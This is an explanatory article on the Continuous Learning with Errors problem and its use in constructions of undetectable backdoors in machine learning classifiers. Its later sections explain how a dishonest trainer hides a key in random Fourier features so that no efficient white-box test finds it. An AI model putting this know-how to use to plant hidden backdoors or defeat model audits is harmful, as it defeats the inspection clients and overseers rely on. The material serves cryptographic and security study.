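# Continuous Learning with Errors and undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

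## Before 2020: lattice problems, hidden directions in random data, and model backdoors

Continuous Learning with Errors (CLWE) is the computational problem of deciding whether a large set of random points in many dimensions follows an ordinary Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, or a Gaussian with a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *Continuous LWE* and proved that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used CLWE in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to show how a firm that trains a model for a client can build in a backdoor, a secret way of changing the model's output on any input. If CLWE is hard, no efficient test can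 find the backdoor, even one that reads every number inside the model.

The two results draw on lattice cryptography, a question in statistics about learning from Gaussian data, and a series of attacks against machine learning systems. These lines of work developed largely separately until 2020.

### Lattices and hardness

An algorithm counts as efficient in this field if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. Researchers can almost never prove that a useful problem has no efficient algorithm, so they prove reductions instead. A reduction from problem A to B is a procedure that would turn any efficient algorithm for B into one for A. If many people have failed to find an efficient algorithm for A over several decades, the reduction makes their failure evidence that B is hard too. That evidence would disappear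 if someone found an efficient algorithm for A.

A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of n linearly independent vectors in n-dimensional space. These vectors are called a basis, and a lattice has many bases. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate all points in the plane with whole-number coordinates, and so do (1000, 1) and (999, 1). The first basis already contains short lattice vectors, but finding one from the second means subtracting one long vector from the other to get (1, 0). Finding a combination that gives a short vector is easy in two dimensions but hard in several hundred.

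Two lattice problems matter here, both with an approximation factor f. In GapSVP, the gap version of the shortest vector problem, the solver gets a basis and a length and must decide whether the shortest nonzero lattice vector is at most that length or more than f times that length, given a promise that one of these is true. In SIVP, the shortest independent vectors problem, the solver must find n linearly independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is at most f times as long as the longest in the best possible set. The difficulty depends on f. When f may grow exponentially with n, a 1982 algorithm by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász solves GapSVP efficiently; when f is very small, the problem is NP-hard. Cryptographers use values in between, where f is a fixed power of n. In his 2010 survey *The Learning with Errors Problem*, Regev reported that the best algorithms for this range took time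 exponential in n and that quantum computers did not seem to help.

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Anyone who picks a secret key at random needs average-case hardness. Worst-case hardness does not guarantee this, because the hard inputs might be so rare that a random choice almost never produces one. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai connected the two for lattices by building a cryptographic function for which any efficient method of breaking random instances would also solve a lattice problem on every lattice.

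### Learning with Errors

Most later lattice cryptography uses the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024), a revision of a 2005 paper, defines it using a whole number q, called the modulus, and a secret vector s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each sample consists of a uniformly random vector a of the same kind and a number b, which is the inner product of a and s plus a small random error, all modulo q (only the remainder after division by q counts). The task is to recover s from many samples, which amounts to solving a system of approximate linear equations.

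If q = 17 and s = (3, 5), then for a = (4, 7) the inner product is 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. With an error of 1, the published number is 14, so an outsider learns only that 4s₁ + 7s₂ is close to 14 modulo 17.

Without errors, Gaussian elimination recovers the secret from about n equations. Suppose a second sample has a = (1, 2) and the exact answer 3 + 10 = 13. The solver multiplies this equation by 4, which gives 4s₁ + 8s₂ = 52, or 1 modulo 17, and subtracts the exact first equation. That leaves s₂ = 1 − 13 = −12, or 5 modulo 17, and then s₁ = 13 − 10 = 3. Now suppose the first answer has an error of +1 and the second an error of −1, so the published answers are 14 and 12. The same steps give s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 12 instead of 5 and 3. Multiplying by 4 turned the second equation's error of −1 into −4, and the subtraction brought in the first equation's error as well. With hundreds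 of unknowns, each step combines hundreds of equations, and the accumulated error soon spreads over the whole range from 0 to q − 1.

A number of equations proportional to n is still normally enough to leave only one secret that approximately fits them all. In the small example, a computer can find it by trying all 289 candidates, but the number of candidates is qⁿ, which grows exponentially with n. A cleverer method by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman looks for small groups of equations whose vectors cancel in all coordinates but one. Keeping the groups small limits how many errors add up, but the method still takes exponential time.

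Regev's main theorem explains the difficulty. It assumes that the errors follow a rounded bell curve with a standard deviation of about αq, where α is a small fraction and αq exceeds 2√n. An efficient algorithm for LWE would then give an efficient quantum algorithm that solves GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice, to within a factor of roughly n/α. Regev used q of about n² and α slightly below 1/√n for encryption, which puts the factor near n^1.5. Smaller errors weaken the guarantee because they raise the factor, which makes the lattice problem easier. One step of the proof needs a quantum computer, and Chris Peikert later removed that step for GapSVP, though only with an exponentially large modulus or a less standard form of the lattice problem.

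Choosing the LWE secret at random also doesn't make the problem easier. Given samples (a, b) for an unknown secret s, anyone can choose a random vector t and add the inner product of a and t to each b. The results are LWE samples for the secret s + t, which is uniformly random whatever s was. An algorithm that works for only a modest share of secrets can therefore be used to solve LWE for every secret, by running it enough times with a fresh t each time.

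### Telling two distributions apart

For encryption, outsiders should be unable to recover the secret or even notice that one exists. The decision version of LWE captures the second requirement. The solver gets either LWE samples or pairs (a, b) in which b is uniformly random and independent of a, and must say which.

An algorithm for such a task is a distinguisher. Its advantage is the absolute difference between its probabilities of answering "yes" on samples from the two distributions. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n as n grows. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage.

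Such distributions can still be very different. Suppose the small example above has twenty equations, with errors of −1, 0 or 1. The 289 secrets and 3²⁰ patterns of error can produce fewer than one in a trillion of the 17²⁰ possible lists of answers, so a uniformly random list almost never fits any secret. An observer with unlimited time can check whether a list fits a secret, but computational indistinguishability only concerns observers with limited time.

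Regev's survey gives a short proof that, for LWE with a prime modulus of moderate size, distinguishing is as hard as finding the secret. To learn s₁, the solver guesses a value k. For each sample, it picks a random number r, adds r to the first entry of a, and adds r times k to b. If k = s₁, the result is still an LWE sample; if not, b becomes uniformly random. The solver can therefore use a distinguisher to check each guess, and it needs at most q guesses per coordinate instead of qⁿ for the whole vector.

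### A secret direction in Gaussian data

In 1997, Ajtai and Dwork's *A public-key cryptosystem with worst-case/average-case equivalence* presented the first public-key encryption scheme whose security rests on the worst-case hardness of a lattice problem. Breaking it involves finding a hidden direction in samples from a continuous distribution, whereas LWE, its descendant, uses whole numbers. The samples cluster in parallel layers, and the secret is the direction perpendicular to them. Bruna and colleagues point out that the gap between neighbouring layers in that scheme is exponentially small in the dimension n, while their own hardness result allows gaps of about 1/√n.

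Nguyen and Stern, in *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem*, found a heuristic attack that recovers the scheme's private key, and ran experiments to assess what a secure implementation would need. The attack is compatible with the security proof, which concerns growing dimensions and does not establish security at any particular key size. Regev (2003), in *New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions*, then offered the first alternative to the scheme, with a much stronger security guarantee. It improved the approximation factor from about n^7 to about n^1.5.

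Statisticians came to hidden directions by asking how fast an algorithm can learn a mixture of several Gaussians from samples. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016; conference version 2017) gave a discouraging answer for a large class of methods, called statistical query algorithms. In this model, due to Michael Kearns, an algorithm submits a bounded function and receives the function's average over the distribution, up to some error τ, instead of looking at individual data points. About 1/τ² samples suffice to simulate one such answer. Many standard methods fit this model, including gradient descent, logistic regression and methods that compare moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on).

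Their hard example is a distribution that is an ordinary Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that direction it consists of k narrow bumps, placed and weighted so that the first 2k − 1 moments exactly match those of a Gaussian. In many dimensions the bumps become thin slabs, which they call "parallel pancakes". Low-order moments therefore can't be used to detect the difference, and testing higher moments requires estimating about n^(2k) separate averages. Projecting the data on a random line does not help either, since the line is nearly perpendicular to the secret direction and the projection looks Gaussian. The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. The corresponding distributions are almost uncorrelated, so a single query of limited precision can rule out only a few. With queries precise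 to about 1/n raised to a multiple of k, the algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of n. Yet a number of samples proportional to k log n contains enough information to identify the distribution.

Unusually, this lower bound rests on no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms. That class excludes Gaussian elimination, which uses individual equations to solve exact linear systems over a finite field easily, even though the same problem is exponentially hard for statistical query algorithms. The bound was therefore good evidence that the pancake problem is hard, but cryptographers could not yet rely on it.

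### Classifiers and adversarial examples

The same distributions soon appeared in machine learning. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "approve" to a loan application. A neural network computes the label through a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, and the adjustable numbers in those steps are its weights. Training sets the weights so that the network labels a collection of examples correctly.

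Classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change chosen to make the classifier err. In photographs, the change can be too slight for a person to see. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, reported that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best defence of the time classified fewer than half of the images correctly under very small changes. Ordinary classifiers scored above 95% on unaltered images.

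They asked whether robust classifiers might exist but be infeasible to find, and built a task with this property. Points of both classes look Gaussian except in a few secret directions, where one class lies in a set of layers and the other lies in the gaps between them. Anyone who knows the directions can determine a point's label, even after the point has been moderately perturbed. They then added one more coordinate, equal to 0 for the first class and to a small fixed number for the second. A learner can easily find a classifier that uses this coordinate, but an attacker can defeat it with a slight shift in the coordinate's value. Learning to use the layers instead takes exponentially many statistical queries.

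Bubeck and colleagues believed that no efficient algorithm could solve the task, but wrote that they could not prove it. The question was still open when their paper appeared at a conference in 2019, although there was already a partial answer. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that a different task is hard for all polynomial-time algorithms, under a standard assumption from number theory. The learner must tell random bits from the output of a generator built on a number N = pq. Anyone who knows the prime factors p and q can do this easily, but under the assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guess without them. Because the data are strings of bits, the result did not prove that the task with layered Gaussians is hard. Later work on backdoors uses the same idea that a secret key can let its holder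 see a pattern in what looks like noise to everyone else.

### Backdoors before 2022

Unlike adversarial examples, which are accidents of training, a backdoor is planted deliberately. Whoever trains the model arranges for a particular small change to an input to change the output, and keeps the means of making that change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could sell applicants a service that alters the last digits of the requested amount so that the classifier always approves the loan. The classifier would still do well when the bank tested it on past applications the firm had never seen, because ordinary applications hardly ever contain the altered digits.

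Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated attacks of this kind in 2017 under the name BadNets. They added images with a small fixed mark, such as a sticker on a stop sign, to the training data under a false label. The resulting network classified clean images well but misclassified those with the mark. In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed a detector based on what they called spectral signatures. It takes the network's internal representations of all training examples with a given label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and discards the examples far out along it, since poisoned ones tend to lie there. The method depends on the poisoned examples having a detectable effect on the variance. The pancakes of Diakonikolas and colleagues have the same variance in every direction, so this kind of search would find nothing in them.

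Further attacks and detectors followed, in what Goldwasser and colleagues call "cat-and-mouse games". Experiments could not settle the matter, because a new attack might evade every published detector and a better detector might later catch it. Papers called backdoors undetectable without defining the word, and in practice it meant that the tested detectors had not found them. Defenders wanted assurance against attacks nobody had yet invented. An attacker who wanted assurance against future detectors needed a clean model and a backdoored one to be computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient detector could tell them apart.

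## From 2020: Continuous LWE, the proof of its hardness and the known attacks

In 2020 Bruna and colleagues arrived at CLWE by rewriting LWE with real numbers instead of whole ones.

### The CLWE problem

The secret in CLWE is a direction in n-dimensional space, given by a vector w of length 1. Each sample consists of a random Gaussian vector y and a number z between 0 and 1, with

z = γ⟨y, w⟩ + e mod 1.

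The inner product ⟨y, w⟩ is the component of y along the secret direction w, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" discards the whole-number part. The parameter γ controls how often z cycles from 0 to 1 as y moves along w, and β controls the size of the error. In the search version, the solver must find w. In the decision version, as with LWE, the solver must distinguish these samples from pairs in which z is uniformly random and independent of y.

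Bruna and colleagues define the "standard Gaussian" as having a density proportional to exp(−π‖y‖²), where ‖y‖ is the length of y. Each coordinate then has variance 1/(2π), or a standard deviation of about 0.4 instead of the usual 1. Likewise, an error of "width" β has a standard deviation of about 0.4β.

Suppose n = 100, γ = 20 and β = 0.01. If the component of y along w is 0.312, then γ⟨y, w⟩ is 6.24. An error of 0.003 makes the sum 6.243, which modulo 1 gives z = 0.243. This number looks random to anyone who doesn't know w, but someone who does can conclude that the component is about 0.012 plus a whole-number multiple of 0.05.

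As with LWE, a random secret is as hard to find as any other. A solver can apply the same random rotation to every y and leave every z unchanged. Since rotation doesn't change the Gaussian distribution of y, this produces valid CLWE samples whose secret direction is uniformly random.

### Gaussian pancakes

Suppose we keep only the samples with z very close to 0 and discard the z values. For these samples γ⟨y, w⟩ is close to a whole number k, so ⟨y, w⟩ is close to k/γ. The remaining vectors therefore lie in thin layers perpendicular to w, about 1/γ apart. The error blurs γ⟨y, w⟩ by about β, so each layer is about β/γ thick. The vectors still follow an ordinary Gaussian in the other n − 1 directions. This distribution is called homogeneous CLWE, and its layers are called Gaussian pancakes.

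In the example, the pancakes are 0.05 apart and 0.0005 thick. The pancakes near the centre hold the most points, and the middle 33 contain about 96% of all points. About 97% of the line along w is nearly empty, so anyone who knows w can recognise the pattern from a few points.

The value z = 0 has probability zero, so the procedure must accept values near 0. Bruna and colleagues keep each sample with a probability that falls off as z moves away from 0, over a small window δ. This keeps at least a fraction δ/4 of the samples and increases the noise from β to √(β² + δ²). If the original z values were uniformly random and independent of y, the kept vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors. A test that distinguishes pancakes from Gaussian data would therefore also solve the decision version of CLWE with the slightly smaller noise β.

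The pancakes in Continuous LWE are evenly spaced, unlike those of Diakonikolas and colleagues. They match the low moments of a Gaussian only approximately, but their even spacing makes the connection to lattices possible.

### From lattices to CLWE

The hardness proof turns a CLWE solver into a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in any lattice L. It follows the plan of Regev's proof for LWE and uses discrete Gaussians and the dual lattice. The discrete Gaussian of width r is the distribution that gives each lattice point x a probability proportional to exp(−π‖x‖²/r²). Sampling from it is easy when r is very large, and when r is small the samples are the short lattice vectors that the algorithm must find. The dual lattice L* consists of all vectors whose inner product with every vector in L is a whole number.

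The algorithm works in rounds. A round begins with discrete Gaussian samples of width r and produces samples at most half as wide.

The first half of the round solves an auxiliary problem, which is to find the offset v between a given point t near the dual lattice L* and the nearest dual vector u. For any sample x from L, ⟨x, t⟩ equals ⟨x, u⟩ + ⟨x, v⟩, and ⟨x, u⟩ is a whole number, so the algorithm can compute ⟨x, v⟩ modulo 1 without knowing v. For example, let L be the multiples of 5 on a line, so that L* is the multiples of 0.2, and let t = 0.63. The nearest dual point is 0.6 and the offset is 0.03. With x = 35, the product 35 × 0.63 is 22.05, or 0.05 modulo 1, and 35 × 0.03 = 1.05 leaves the same remainder. On a line, rounding t gives the offset, but in hundreds of dimensions no known efficient algorithm finds the nearest dual vector at the distances needed here.

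The pair (x, ⟨x, v⟩ mod 1) is almost a CLWE sample whose secret is the direction of v, but x is a lattice point and CLWE needs a continuous Gaussian. The algorithm therefore adds Gaussian noise to x, adds some more to the inner product, and divides the noisy vector by about r. The result is statistically very close to a CLWE sample with γ roughly r‖v‖.

The noise added to x must be at least as wide as the lattice's smoothing parameter, the width at which noise blurs the gaps between lattice points. This noise also adds an error to the equation for z. The error is about γ/r times as wide as the noise and must stay within β. Both conditions can hold only while r is at least about γ/β times the smoothing parameter, which limits how short the final vectors can be.

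A solver for the search version of CLWE would now give the offset v. The theorem assumes only a solver for the decision version, which answers yes or no. Bruna and colleagues therefore use a guided random walk that Peikert, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz developed in 2017. If the algorithm subtracts a guess from t, the hidden offset becomes the difference between v and the guess. How often the solver answers "yes" depends on the length of this difference, so the algorithm can use that frequency to tell whether a step has brought the guess closer to v. The guess ends up exponentially close to v, and an older algorithm by László Babai then finds v exactly.

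The second half of the round needs a quantum computer. Regev had shown that an algorithm for finding offsets of length up to d in L* can be used to sample from the discrete Gaussian on L of width √n/(√2·d). The quantum computer prepares a superposition of points near the dual lattice and uses the offset-finding algorithm to erase the record of which dual vector each point belongs to. A Fourier transform then turns the spread of width d around each dual vector into a discrete Gaussian on L, with a width proportional to 1/d.

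The condition γ ≥ 2√n comes from this step. Known methods can find offsets up to about 1/r from the samples alone, but the quantum step would then produce samples of width about r√n, which is wider than before. The CLWE solver makes it possible to find offsets up to γ/(√2·r), which reduces the new width to r√n/γ. If γ is at least 2√n, the width at least halves in each round.

After a number of rounds proportional to n, the width is down to about 2√n/β times the smoothing parameter, and the construction cannot reduce it further. Samples from a discrete Gaussian are at most about √n times as long as its width. Up to a logarithmic factor, the smoothing parameter is at most the length of the longest vector in a set of n linearly independent lattice vectors, chosen to make this length as small as possible. Multiplying these bounds gives the result for SIVP, and GapSVP follows by a similar argument.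 If β is between 0 and 1, γ is at least 2√n, and γ/β grows no faster than a power of n, an efficient CLWE solver gives an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems with an approximation factor of Õ(n/β), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted.

As in Regev's theorem for LWE, less noise means a weaker guarantee. In the example with n = 100 and β = 0.01, n/β is 10,000. Existing software easily finds vectors that short in 100 dimensions, so these parameters illustrate the geometry but aren't secure.

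### Attacks on easier versions

Bruna and colleagues originally hoped to use CLWE to find faster quantum algorithms for lattice problems. They found none, but they found efficient attacks on versions of CLWE with no noise and faster attacks on versions with widely spaced layers.

If β is 0, the algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász (LLL) recovers the secret in polynomial time. From n + 1 samples, it finds integers c₁, c₂, … that make c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … an extremely short vector, of length around 2^(−n/2). The inner product of this vector with γw is far smaller than 1, so reducing it modulo 1 loses no information. The same combination of the z values therefore gives the inner product exactly, which is a linear equation for w. Repeating this n times gives enough equations to find w.

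The attack corresponds to Gaussian elimination for LWE, and both fail for the same reason once there is noise. The attack multiplies the error in each sample by a huge whole number. It still works if β is exponentially small, but the hardness theorem excludes that case by limiting γ/β to a power of n.

The second attack estimates the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, and checks whether any direction has a different variance from the others. An ordinary Gaussian has variance 1/(2π) in every direction, while the pancakes have a slightly different variance along w.

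How well this attack works depends on γ. The variance of very thin pancakes along w is a ratio of two sums over the evenly spaced points k/γ, and the variance of a Gaussian is the same ratio with integrals in place of the sums. Such sums approximate the integral of a bell curve extremely well, so the two variances differ by an amount of order γ²·exp(−πγ²), which is about 10⁻⁵ at γ = 2 and about 10⁻⁵⁴³ at γ = 20. With m samples, the estimated covariance matrix has an error of about √(n/m), so in 100 dimensions the attack needs hundreds of billions of samples at γ = 2 and more than 10^1000 at γ = 20.

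The running time is about exp(γ²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If γ grows like n^0.4, the attack takes time exponential in n^0.8. The time becomes exponential in n when γ reaches the order of √n, where the hardness theorem begins to apply. Bruna and colleagues conclude that their condition on γ is nearly the best possible. An attack on LWE by Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge is more complicated but has the same running time, with the absolute size of the error in place of γ.

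Bruna and colleagues also proved, without any assumption about lattices, that taking more elaborate averages of the samples does not help much. When γ is of order √n, a statistical query algorithm, which uses only approximate averages, needs exponentially many queries even if each answer is exponentially precise. For other methods, the main evidence of hardness is the reduction from lattice problems.

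### Gaussian mixtures

The reduction also settled whether an efficient algorithm can perform density estimation for mixtures of Gaussians, which means producing a function close to the mixture's overall density. Researchers had asked about this easier goal because estimating the centre and shape of every component can require exponentially many samples, as the components may overlap.

The pancakes are a mixture of Gaussians. There are infinitely many layers, but samples almost never fall in the outer ones. The layers outside the central 2k + 1 have a total probability of at most 2·exp(−πk²/(β² + γ²)). To make this negligible for a polynomial number of samples, k has to be about γ√(log n). With γ = 2√n, the truncated mixture has on the order of √(n log n) components.

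Suppose an efficient algorithm could estimate the density of any such mixture. A solver could then tell pancakes from Gaussian data by running the algorithm on the samples and comparing its estimate with the Gaussian density at a few random points. The two nearly agree for Gaussian data but differ greatly over much of the space for pancakes. This would break CLWE and, with a quantum computer, solve the lattice problems. The individual pancakes barely overlap, so overlap between components does not explain the difficulty.

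Bruna and colleagues also answered Bubeck and colleagues' question about robust classifiers. The task needs layers far enough apart that a small change to a point does not move it from one class to the other, but with one secret direction the gap is 1/γ, which is at most 1/(2√n). Bruna and colleagues proved that the pancakes stay hard to detect with m secret directions at right angles to one another, provided that n − m still grows like a power of n. The distance between components then grows to about √m/γ, which can be close to 1. In the proof, they add the directions one at a time. An algorithm that can tell m secret directions from none must detect at least one of these additions, so it could be used to solve the problem with a single direction.

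### A reduction directly from LWE

The proof by Bruna and colleagues needs a quantum computer and reworks many of the techniques behind LWE's hardness proof. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a simpler proof that converts LWE samples into CLWE samples. It starts with an LWE secret s of known length with whole-number entries, such as a vector of 1s and −1s. The procedure divides the random vector a by q and adds a little noise to make its entries continuous. It then adds random whole numbers to the entries, chosen so that the result follows a Gaussian. These additions change the inner product with s by a whole number, which disappears modulo 1. Finally, a random rotation hides the special form of s. The resulting γ equals the length of s up to logarithmic factors, and β is about the LWE error divided by q.

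Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues had already given a classical reduction from GapSVP to LWE in 2013. Gupte and colleagues combined it with their reduction from LWE to CLWE to prove that a classical algorithm for CLWE would yield a classical algorithm for GapSVP. However, this proof bases the hardness of CLWE in n dimensions on lattices in only √n dimensions, so the classical guarantee is much weaker at any given size. For n = 10,000, the lattices have dimension 100. They also reduced CLWE with secrets of a discrete form to LWE.

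Secrets with few nonzero entries are shorter, which gives a smaller γ and fewer pancakes. If no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE, density estimation is hard for mixtures of n^ε Gaussians, for any constant ε > 0. Under the stronger assumption that LWE takes nearly exponential time, density estimation is hard even for (log n)^(1+ε) Gaussians. Efficient algorithms exist for any constant number of Gaussians, so under this assumption only a narrow range between the two remains unresolved.

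These results allow γ to be far below 2√n without contradicting the covariance attack. For γ = n^δ with a small constant δ, the attack takes time exponential in n^(2δ), which is superpolynomial. It takes polynomial time only when γ is around √(log n), just below the smallest values that Gupte and colleagues reached.

### The lattice results of 2026

All of this depends on lattice problems being hard, and several results in 2026 raised doubts about that assumption. In the most serious challenge, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, Simon (2026) claimed on July 31 that a quantum computer could efficiently approximate shortest lattice vectors to within a polynomial factor. This would have removed the basis of Bruna and colleagues' theorem. By August 15, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had refuted the claim, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time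 Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts. They proved that the algorithm discards too much information to work, so the problem could not be fixed by a better analysis.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (Gupte, November 2026) gives a quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to LWE. Most of the algorithm came from a conversation with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. A version of the problem is equivalent to LWE when the solver gets polynomially many samples, but the new algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many, which the known conversion from LWE cannot produce. Gupte therefore states that the algorithm gives no new attack on LWE for any choice of parameters.

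Later that month, Anthropic published a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, found by one of its Claude models. These lattices have a symmetry. In the simplest case, if (a, b, c, d) belongs to the lattice, then so does (−d, a, b, c). The symmetry makes encryption more efficient, and the main American standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures rely on such lattices. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical earlier attacks ignored the symmetry. The new algorithm exploits it, but has an advantage only when the symmetric blocks are extremely large. The standards use blocks of 256, 512 or 1,024 coordinates.

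CLWE isn't affected in the same way, because its hardness theorem covers all lattices. An efficient CLWE solver would find short vectors even in lattices with no symmetry, where Anthropic's algorithm does not apply. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the results before publication. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better classical attack on mainstream systems, whether their lattices are structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on those that use unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

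CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that such systems are secure. The strength of evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on what the model tried and for how long, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish those details. It also mentioned slightly subexponential classical attacks that other researchers derived from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. Those attacks also concern structured lattices.

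NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. This is less relevant to CLWE than CIRG's assessment, because NIST was judging particular systems at fixed sizes and its main lattice standards use structured lattices.

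## From 2022: a backdoor hidden in the random numbers of a training run

Some training methods begin by drawing many random Gaussian vectors. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can draw Gaussian pancakes instead and keep the secret direction as a backdoor key.

### Definitions

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor with three algorithms. Train is the honest training method the client asked for. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier that labels every input 1 or −1. Backdoor takes the same examples and returns a classifier and a backdoor key. Activate takes an input and the key, and returns a new input within a fixed distance of the original. The backdoored classifier gives the new input the opposite label.

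The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable, whatever the data. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for tests that receive the model's full description, including its weights. In both cases the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as one from Train, because otherwise a test could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Undetectability is defined relative to a particular training method, so a model that is hard to distinguish from one method's output may be easy to distinguish from another's.

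A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing it used does not significantly help an outsider find a new altered input, even when the outsider has the model and can ask the key holder to alter many inputs of the outsider's choice. The definition compares the outsider's success with and without these examples, because many classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. None of these definitions requires the key to give its holder an ability that outsiders lack.

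### A backdoor for any model

The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The trainer adds a component to a finished model that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model and outputs the label encoded in one particular bit of the input. Otherwise the model works as before. To use the backdoor, the key holder sets that bit and writes in a valid signature. Outsiders cannot forge signatures, so they cannot find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing old signatures does not help them sign new inputs. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable and non-replicable, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is the most basic assumption in cryptography. However, the checking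 component is part of the network, so a client who inspects the weights may find it.

### Flipping every cosine

The CLWE construction hides the backdoor from white-box tests too, but only for models trained with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The honest trainer draws many random Gaussian vectors g, and for each one a random number b between 0 and 1. Each pair turns an input x into a number called a feature:

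cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Training then sets one final weight for each feature. To classify an input, the model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs the score's sign. The vectors g never change after the trainer draws them.

The dishonest trainer first picks a key, a vector of the same kind as the inputs. The trainer then draws every g so that ⟨g, key⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 7.5 or −12.5. Adding the key to an input x adds ⟨g, key⟩ to ⟨g, x⟩. The whole-number part doesn't change the cosine, and the remaining half cycle reverses its sign.

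Suppose a model has only two features. For some input, the values of ⟨g, x⟩ + b, known as the phases, are 0.1 and 0.3 modulo 1, and the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The cosines are 0.809 and −0.309, so the score is 0.485 − 0.247 = +0.238. After the key holder adds the key to the input, the phases are 0.6 and 0.8, the cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and the score is −0.238. The score also changes sign with thousands of features, whatever the final weights are. The dishonest trainer can therefore train those weights in the usual way, on the client's own data.

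Goldwasser and colleagues misplace a bracket in their pseudocode for the backdoored features, and so add b after the multiplication by 2π. Their honest algorithm and proof use the formula above. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*.

The inner products are only approximately half-integers, so the new score is only approximately the negative of the old one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that no valid input has a score extremely close to zero, and make the pancakes thin enough that the total error stays below the smallest absolute score. Thinner pancakes mean a smaller β, which weakens the hardness guarantee.

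### Why no efficient test finds it

The vectors g are Gaussian pancakes. If w is the secret direction, the key is γw, so the length of the key equals the density γ of the layers. The distribution differs from homogeneous CLWE only in that ⟨g, key⟩ is close to a half-integer instead of a whole number. The hardness proof still applies, because adding ½ to every z in a set of CLWE samples turns one case into the other and leaves uniformly random values of z uniformly random.

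An efficient test that could tell backdoored models from honest ones would also solve CLWE. Someone with a collection of vectors, either Gaussian or pancakes, could use them as the vectors g, draw the numbers b, train the final weights and run the test on the finished model. Building the model this way is exactly Train if the vectors are Gaussian and exactly Backdoor if they are pancakes, so the test would tell the two kinds of vectors apart with the same advantage.

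The argument still works if the test also receives the training data and all the random numbers, because whoever runs the procedure has these too. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would help the client only if it also showed that the random numbers were genuine.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar white-box construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network's random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that has few nonzero entries. The construction's security depends on how hard it is to detect such a direction, a problem known as sparse PCA.

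### A key that changes few coordinates

The hardness theorem requires γ to be at least 2√n in n dimensions, and the key has length γ. Goldwasser and colleagues use Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.4, so a key of length 2√n more than meets the condition. But for a model with D = 10,000 input coordinates, such a key would have length 200 and change every coordinate.

To avoid this, the trainer builds the pancakes in a smaller dimension d. He picks d of the D coordinates at random, fills them with a d-dimensional pancake vector, and fills the rest with independent Gaussian numbers. With d = 100, the key changes only 100 of the 10,000 coordinates and has length 20, so it typically changes each of those 100 by about 2. If the d-dimensional vectors were ordinary Gaussians, the same procedure would produce ordinary Gaussian vectors in D dimensions. A test that distinguishes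 the D-dimensional pancake vectors from Gaussian ones would therefore also distinguish the d-dimensional ones, once they are extended in this way.

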